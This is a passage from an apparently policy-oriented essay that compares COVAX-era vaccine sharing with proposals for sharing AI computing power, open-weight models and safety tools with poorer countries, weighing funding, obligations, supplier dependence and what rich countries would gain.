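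The UN's advisory body on AI made a similar proposal in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, which ITS Rio summarises. The body recommended an independently managed Global AI Fund with money from public and private sources. The fund would pay for a shared pool of computing power for training models, as well as data sets, ready-made models, and tools for testing whether models are safe. Including the testing tools is sensible because most of them cost little to share.

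The UN's members have been more cautious than their advisers. In 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which supports "affordable compute resources" for developing countries and stresses the need for more investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists. Like the 2021 Security Council resolution that invited rich countries to donate vaccines, it commits no government to a sum. ITS Rio had suggested launching its alliance at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit produced a foundation, Current AI, with an initial $400 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, but the foundation's purpose was to support AI in the public interest more generally.

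Regional data centres appeal to governments that don't want to rent all their computing power from abroad. A hub in Nairobi could serve universities across East Africa, keep sensitive health data in the region, and train local engineers. It would still depend on foreign chips, and under the American rule of November 2026 a similar hub in Brazil might need a licence from Washington to import them. A host government could also favour its own users when the computers were busy, as India did with vaccines in 2021. Member countries could reduce that risk by dividing the machines among several sites and agreeing in advance how much computing time each country would get.

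### Open-weight models

The alternative to sharing vaccine doses was to share the technology for making them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the open-weight model, which a university in Accra can run on its own or rented computers and adapt to local languages without asking for permission.

Sharing an open-weight model is far easier than sharing vaccine technology, which required willing partners, experienced staff and a lot of money. A trained model already contains most of what the user needs, and copying it costs almost nothing. Neither the developer nor its government can take a copy back. An open-weight model on a computer in Accra would have kept working when the American order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two of its models.

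The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. This delay does little harm for most purposes. A clinic that uses AI to translate leaflets, for example, can manage with a model that is a few months old. The delay matters more in computer security, because a bank needs to find flaws in its systems before attackers with a newer model do. It also mattered more with vaccines, where a delay of a few months left many countries short of doses when the Delta wave arrived.

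Open-weight models still require computers to run them, and the largest need expensive chips. A ministry in Malawi may be able to download a model for free but not afford to run it. The supply of new models is also insecure, because no developer has to release the next one. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies, which might stop releasing them if their government decided that the models were too valuable to give away or if the companies could earn more by selling access. Countries would keep the models they had, but those would soon be out of date.

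The main objection to open release is that it also gives everyone dangerous abilities. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, a user can remove the safeguards and work in private, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. The people harmed might well be in the countries that open release was meant to help. A ministry with one technician is an easier target for hackers than a large American bank, and a new disease would do the most damage where hospitals are weakest.

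Supporters of open models reply that closed models also give dangerous help, since users keep finding ways around the safeguards, and that defenders need strong tools as much as attackers do. They can also argue that the delay between closed and open models gives defenders a head start, which was also the reasoning behind Project Glasswing.

The reply is fairly good for computer security, where defenders can fix a known flaw, though many organisations are slow to install the fix. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than writing a software update. This seems a good reason to test, before release, whether each model could give real help to someone making such a weapon, and to withhold the few that could. It does little to justify opposing open release in general, because most of what a school or clinic wants from AI has nothing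 to do with weapons.

### The AI proposals and COVAX's four weaknesses

The AI proposals do best on money and worst on obligations.

| Proposal | Money in time | Binding duty to share | Less reliance on a few suppliers | Limits on buying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alliance | Possible, through bonds | No | Partly, if it rents from several companies | No |
| UN Global AI Fund | Depends on voluntary gifts | No | Partly, through shared models and data | No |
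| Regional data centres | Needs large sums at the start | Only among the members | More sites, but the same chipmakers | No |
| Open-weight models | Little needed for the model, more to run it | No | Yes, for models already released | Unnecessary, because copies do not run out |

None of these proposals would make a rich country or a large company give up computing power it wanted for itself. A counterpart to the WHO's 20% would be a rule that large cloud companies reserve a small part of their capacity for users in poorer countries, free or at cost. Governments could make this reservation a condition of something the companies need, such as an export licence or permission to build a data centre. Love's argument about vaccines applies here too, since a government has the most influence when a company is asking it for permission.

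Countries would give up less under such a rule than by sharing vaccines, because a cloud company that lends a thousand chips for a month gets them back, while donated doses are gone. But the promise would also be easier to break, because a government that felt threatened could order the company to take its chips back, and researchers in Ghana would lose them in the middle of a project. A written contract with compensation for early withdrawal would help, provided that the government did not protect the company from paying, as American law protected suppliers with priority-rated orders.

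### What a rich country would gain by joining

The Pandemic Agreement offers rich countries early samples of new viruses, which they need. A sample from a country with few laboratories could bring forward a vaccine for everyone by weeks. Vaccinating people abroad also slows the spread of the disease and the appearance of variants. Countries that stay out still get some of these benefits, which is one reason the United States may feel it can do without the agreement.

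Rich countries benefit less obviously from sharing AI than from sharing vaccines. Giving a farmer in Zambia a better chatbot does not make an American user safer. Rich countries have some interest in better computer security elsewhere, because criminals can use badly protected computers in one country to attack another, and banks all over the world are connected. This is a reason to share software fixes and security tools, and perhaps to pay technicians to install them, but it does little to justify giving away large amounts of computing power.

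A government may also share AI to gain influence. David Sacks's argument that the United States is safer if others build on American technology is more convincing for countries that are not rivals than it was for China. Companies would gain customers who were used to their products. But a government that shares to win influence will prefer to choose the recipients itself, which leaves out countries whose support no government is seeking, as happened with vaccine diplomacy.

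A more ambitious bargain would give countries access to computing power and strong models if they agreed to protect them from theft, report accidents and not develop certain dangerous systems. In return, rich countries would get some assurance about what others were doing with AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar exchange, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to help with peaceful nuclear technology.

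A promise not to build dangerous AI is most valuable when it comes from a country able to build it, and most of those countries are rich or very large. The United States would gain much more from such a promise by China than from one by Malawi. But it would be reluctant to supply China with chips in exchange, since it could not be sure how China's army would use them. Poorer countries would have more bargaining power if they negotiated as a group, because a safety agreement is less valuable if dangerous projects can move to a country outside it.

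They can also offer other things, including electricity, land for data centres, minerals, and data in languages that AI companies want their models to learn. None of these gives one country much bargaining power, since a company refused by Kenya can go to Ethiopia. An AI fund would therefore face the same competition as the WHO's system for sharing samples. If an American or Chinese company offered a government cheap computing time next month in exchange for a data-centre site and ten years of health records, many ministers would find it hard to refuse and wait for the UN.
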